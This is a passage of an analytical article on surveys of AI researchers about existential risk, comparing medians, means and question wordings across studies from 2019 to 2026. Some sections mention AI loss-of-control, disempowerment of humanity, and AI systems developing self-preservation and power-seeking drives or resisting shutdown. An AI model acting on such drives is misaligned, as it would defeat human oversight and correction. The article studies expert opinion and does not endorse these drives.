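Other forecasters have moved towards earlier dates since 2023. Grace and colleagues report that the median date for general AI on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. Sarma and colleagues found that by early 2026, forecasts from prediction markets and from models based on computing power centred on the 2030s. These forecasts mostly use easier definitions than the survey's "every task", which explains part of the gap from its 2047 date.

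The Forecasting Research Institute now questions the same panel of experts repeatedly instead of starting afresh every few years. In the first results from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, published in November 2025, the average expert gave about a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI compresses years of research into days or weeks and outperforms any human software engineer. The panel was not forecasting HLMI, so its figure cannot be used directly to update the 2047 date.

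The 2024 round of the ESPAI could do that, since it repeats the series' questions. But in early 2026, Sarma and colleagues were still using the 2023 round as the most recent large survey of experts. Even the 2024 answers would predate the mathematical results of 2026.

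## What the researchers said about risk, and how to read it

In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked participants to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100% probability among five kinds of long-run outcome for humanity: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad and extremely bad. Nearly all participants, 2,704 people, answered. The median probability they gave to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, was 5%, and the mean was 9%. Extremely bad outcomes had at least a 10% chance according to 38% of them, and 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

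The median, the mean and the share at or above a threshold can lead to different headlines about the same answers. Suppose five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 29%. The median is the middle answer, 5%. The mean is 9%, and two of the five, or 40%, gave at least 10%. These figures are close to the survey's own. If the highest answer had been 54% instead of 29%, the mean would have been 14%, but the median and the share giving at least 10% would have stayed the same.

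The comparison with 2022 also depends on which figure is used. Between the two rounds, the mean fell from 14% to 9% and the share of respondents giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, while the median stayed at 5%. The median alone doesn't show this fall in concern, which came even though researchers expected HLMI sooner than they had in 2022. The team averaged everyone's probabilities to get its headline date, and the same method applied to risk gives 9%. The median is less sensitive to a few extreme answers, but the mean suits a reader who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right.

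"Researchers put the chance of extinction at 5%" is a poor summary because 42% of respondents gave less than 5%. The question also set no deadline, was conditional on high-level machine intelligence being built, and mentioned extinction only as an example of an extremely bad outcome. The Washington Examiner's *AI 'superintelligence' would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) attributed the claim to researchers in general in its headline, but to a majority of them in its text.

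More than half of the respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance still thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. This group made up about a third of all respondents, and 48% of everyone who thought good outcomes more likely. Among the pessimists, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

### Three questions about extinction

Each respondent also saw one of three randomly assigned versions of a question directly about extinction. In the general version, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The loss-of-control version covered the same outcome, but only if it resulted from people's inability to control advanced AI systems. The 100-year version added a time limit to the general one.

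| Version | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Loss of control | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The figures in the top two rows would be inconsistent if they came from one person. Any extinction that follows from losing control of AI is also caused by AI advances, so the loss-of-control version should have the lower figure. But different people answered each version, and naming a cause may have raised the figure by making the disaster easier to imagine.

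The median doubles, which makes this effect look bigger than it is. The shares of respondents who gave at least 10% differ by only four points, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eleven. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% once half of them give 10% or more.

There is a larger discrepancy between the general version and the five-outcome question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) gives a mean of 16.2% for the general version, compared with 9% for extremely bad outcomes in the five-outcome question. Grace and colleagues call the answers "mostly consistent", which is true of the medians. If anything, the five-outcome question should have had the higher mean, since it assumed HLMI and its worst category was at least as broad. One possible reason for the gap is that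 people with no idea give about 50% when asked about a single event, but something nearer 20% when they have to divide 100% among five outcomes.

Other surveys of researchers also show how much the answers depend on how the question is asked. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues put the five-outcome question to authors from NeurIPS and ICML, and the median for extremely bad outcomes was 2%. In 2022 Michael and colleagues surveyed computational linguists, and 36% agreed that decisions by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Some respondents objected to the comparison and, as IFLScience reported, said they would have agreed with milder wording.

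### Small probabilities

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2023) found a far larger effect when they asked college graduates about existential risk from AI. Grace and colleagues report that the estimates differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the team asked the question. People gave much lower estimates when they saw example odds of other unlikely events.

An error of that size would change what governments ought to do. With eight billion people, a 5% risk of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, while a risk a million times smaller means 400. If researchers who wrote "5%" meant only "small", we can learn little from the survey's medians about how large the danger is.

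Grace and colleagues suggest that AI researchers may be less prone to overestimating small probabilities because they are used to working with numbers. They also point out that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave extremely bad outcomes higher probabilities, whereas practice with small probabilities should have lowered their estimates if it corrected this bias. This is only weakly reassuring, because the difference between the groups was modest and someone can think about AI for years without learning to tell a 1% risk from a 0.001% risk. Showing example odds to a random half of respondents would be a simple and direct test of whether they overestimate small probabilities.

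Karger's team also asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the 88 superforecasters. The experts' confidence interval ran from about 0.5% to 10%, so their answer is compatible with the ESPAI's 5%, especially as the ESPAI's questions also covered disempowerment. The superforecasters were clearly less worried, but they earned their records on questions with much nearer deadlines, and nobody has a record of forecasting extinction. Even their figure amounts to about 30 million expected deaths, which would justify a good deal of precaution.

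### Other concerns, and what to do about them

In the survey, 1,345 researchers rated how much concern eleven AI scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information, such as deepfakes, ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Manipulation of public opinion came next at 79%, followed by authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations and dangerous groups using it to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses (both 73%), and worsening economic inequality (71%). A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with wrongly set goals came seventh in the paper's chart. The ratings do not separate how bad a scenario would be from how likely it is, so the high rating for deepfakes may only mean that researchers were sure they would happen.

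Respondents disagreed about how fast AI should develop. Grace and colleagues asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, assuming any change in speed affected all projects equally. Of those who answered, 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 39% faster progress (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). Only 5% chose "much slower", while 16% chose "much faster".

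Respondents agreed more about safety research. Seventy percent wanted society to give it more priority, and nearly half of those wanted "much more". AI Impacts says the share of all respondents who chose "much more" has more than doubled since 2016. The question defined safety research as any work aimed mainly at reducing risks from AI, so these answers don't show support for research on extinction in particular.

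Another block of questions summarised the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI system may do exactly what it is asked and still produce something nobody wanted. Some 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Yet respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. In a separate question, 55% said people's concerns about future AI risks were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. Many of these researchers evidently take the danger seriously and also think the public is worried for the wrong reasons.

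Researchers' views on an intelligence explosion have hardly changed since 2016. The only median that moved was the estimated chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within thirty years of HLMI, which rose from 50% to 60%.

### What the numbers are worth

In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace gives two reasons for collecting guesses like these. First, people had often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, which would be a strong reason for the public to relax if it were true. Second, policymakers who choose between rushing a technology and regulating it are already implicitly guessing at the harms and benefits, and Grace thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the policymakers' unstated ones.

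Her first reason is more convincing because it does not depend on the probabilities being accurate. Someone who distrusts every percentage in the survey can still see from the answers about Russell's argument that many AI researchers take the problem seriously.

One objection to her second reason is that these particular guesses are too poor to use. Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take part, told Scientific American that he doubted most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis". Respondents were also not asked to justify their predictions. Dietterich would rather fund research that assesses each risk and benefit. Grace largely agrees, writing that the forecasts are rough and that more dedicated analysis is often a better response than acting on the exact numbers. They differ on whether a survey helps bring about that analysis or gives the public a false impression of knowledge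 in the meantime.

Grace and colleagues also note that averages of many noisy predictions can be fairly accurate. Averaging works when people err in different directions and their errors cancel out. A misleading question pushes everyone's answers in the same direction, and adding respondents doesn't correct that error.

Dietterich objected more specifically to the questions in which respondents had to assume HLMI will be built. Not every researcher accepts that assumption, and he argued that almost any answer could then support an alarming conclusion. But the three extinction questions were about "future AI advances" or "future advanced AI systems", and respondents gave higher estimates on those than on the question that assumed HLMI. Tim van Erven, who took part and regretted it, objected that the survey never specified how extinction would happen. The loss-of-control version did include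 a cause, though only in outline, and the estimates were no lower.

The estimates are also ambiguous about what respondents expected people to do about the danger. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about superhuman AI, says that people in Silicon Valley trade their "p(doom)", or personal probability of an AI catastrophe, like baseball cards. It says even 5% should cause extreme alarm, but it also distinguishes people who think the world cannot prevent a catastrophe from people who think it can but won't. Low numbers are ambiguous in the same way. One researcher may say 5% because the technology seems fairly safe, and another because governments seem likely to step in, so the two would give a government opposite advice.

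Kestin and Soares dealt with this by telling respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded". They surveyed an audience at Harvard in March 2026, before and after a talk by Soares. The median answer before the talk was in the 40–60% range, far above the ESPAI's 5%. The wording may explain some of the gap, but the 89 respondents had also chosen to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they picked from seven ranges instead of writing a number.

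The changes during the event are more informative. After about an hour of talk, discussion and questions, nine of the 15 people who knew little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Some of the newcomers may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Still, if an hour can move people this much, the 5% median among ESPAI respondents who had barely considered the subject probably reflects first impressions more than settled views.

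### Why experts disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind the probabilities. The 111 respondents, about two-thirds of them academic researchers, rated their agreement with nine statements, and their answers formed two clusters. People in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool that has no goals of its own and can be switched off if it misbehaves. People in the other expect sufficiently advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control. The ESPAI's respondents were also unsure on this point. Of eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have in 2043, taking actions to attain power was the only one with a median answer below "even chance".

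If that is the real disagreement, experiments on whether AI systems resist shutdown or seek power might resolve it where asking for more percentages would not, because the two camps expect different results.

Field also found that the least worried respondents knew the least about AI safety. Across the sample, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. This is the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would share some sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Field concludes that safety advocates should start by explaining the basic concepts. But worried people also have more reason to read about safety. About 9% of the sample were safety researchers, mostly recruited through a fellowship in the field, and their knowledge and worry would produce some of this pattern even if the two were unrelated among everyone else.

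### Later surveys

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, reject the ESPAI's approach altogether. They argue that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had privileged access to the future, and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. In June and July 2024 they asked AI researchers an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% of the 3,718 answers named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* contrasts this sharply with the familiar story of researchers fixated on long-term threats.

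The two surveys conflict less than that suggests. A researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still name deepfakes as the biggest worry, and ESPAI respondents also put misinformation at the top. The 3% also depends on how O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the answers, because they counted "alignment and control" (4%), "advanced AI" (2%), unspecified "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1%) separately. Adding these to the 3% gives at most 12%, which would be the largest group, although some answers may fall into more than one category and not all concern catastrophe. Even so, existential risk was the main worry of only a small minority.

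In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, too, belief in powerful AI went with both hope and worry. The 51% of respondents who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable were much more likely than the others to agree that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. Tech Brew (2025) reported that they were also more likely to see more benefits than risks overall. But 5% of them named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not think it inevitable.

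In June 2026 the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* described a study of 272 experts from industry, academia, government and the wider community. MIT Sloan, whose researchers co-wrote the study, reported that the catastrophic risks were far above standard thresholds for tolerable risk. The participants were specialists in AI risk, though, so their answers are harder to compare with the ESPAI's and do not show what ordinary AI researchers think.

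*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026, has the signatures of 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The statement is good evidence that concern extends to the top of the industry, and the 2023 survey under-represented industry researchers. But it does not show what share of employees agree, and the signatories ask for the ability to slow down, which people can support without wanting to use it yet.

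In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (November 2026), Sandle reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. This looks like a large shift from 2023, when 35% preferred slower progress. Opinion might well have moved, since AI has made what Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) calls "breathtaking leaps" in autonomy, cyber capability and speeding up AI research.

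The two figures do not establish a shift, however, because they come from different questions. The 2023 survey asked about the speed of AI progress as a whole and did not offer stopping as an option. A researcher who wants faster progress in medical AI and a halt to the largest models could have answered "somewhat faster" in 2023 and still be in the 2026 majority. Differences in who was invited or who replied could also explain part of the gap. Asking authors from the same six venues the exact 2023 question would show how far opinion has moved.
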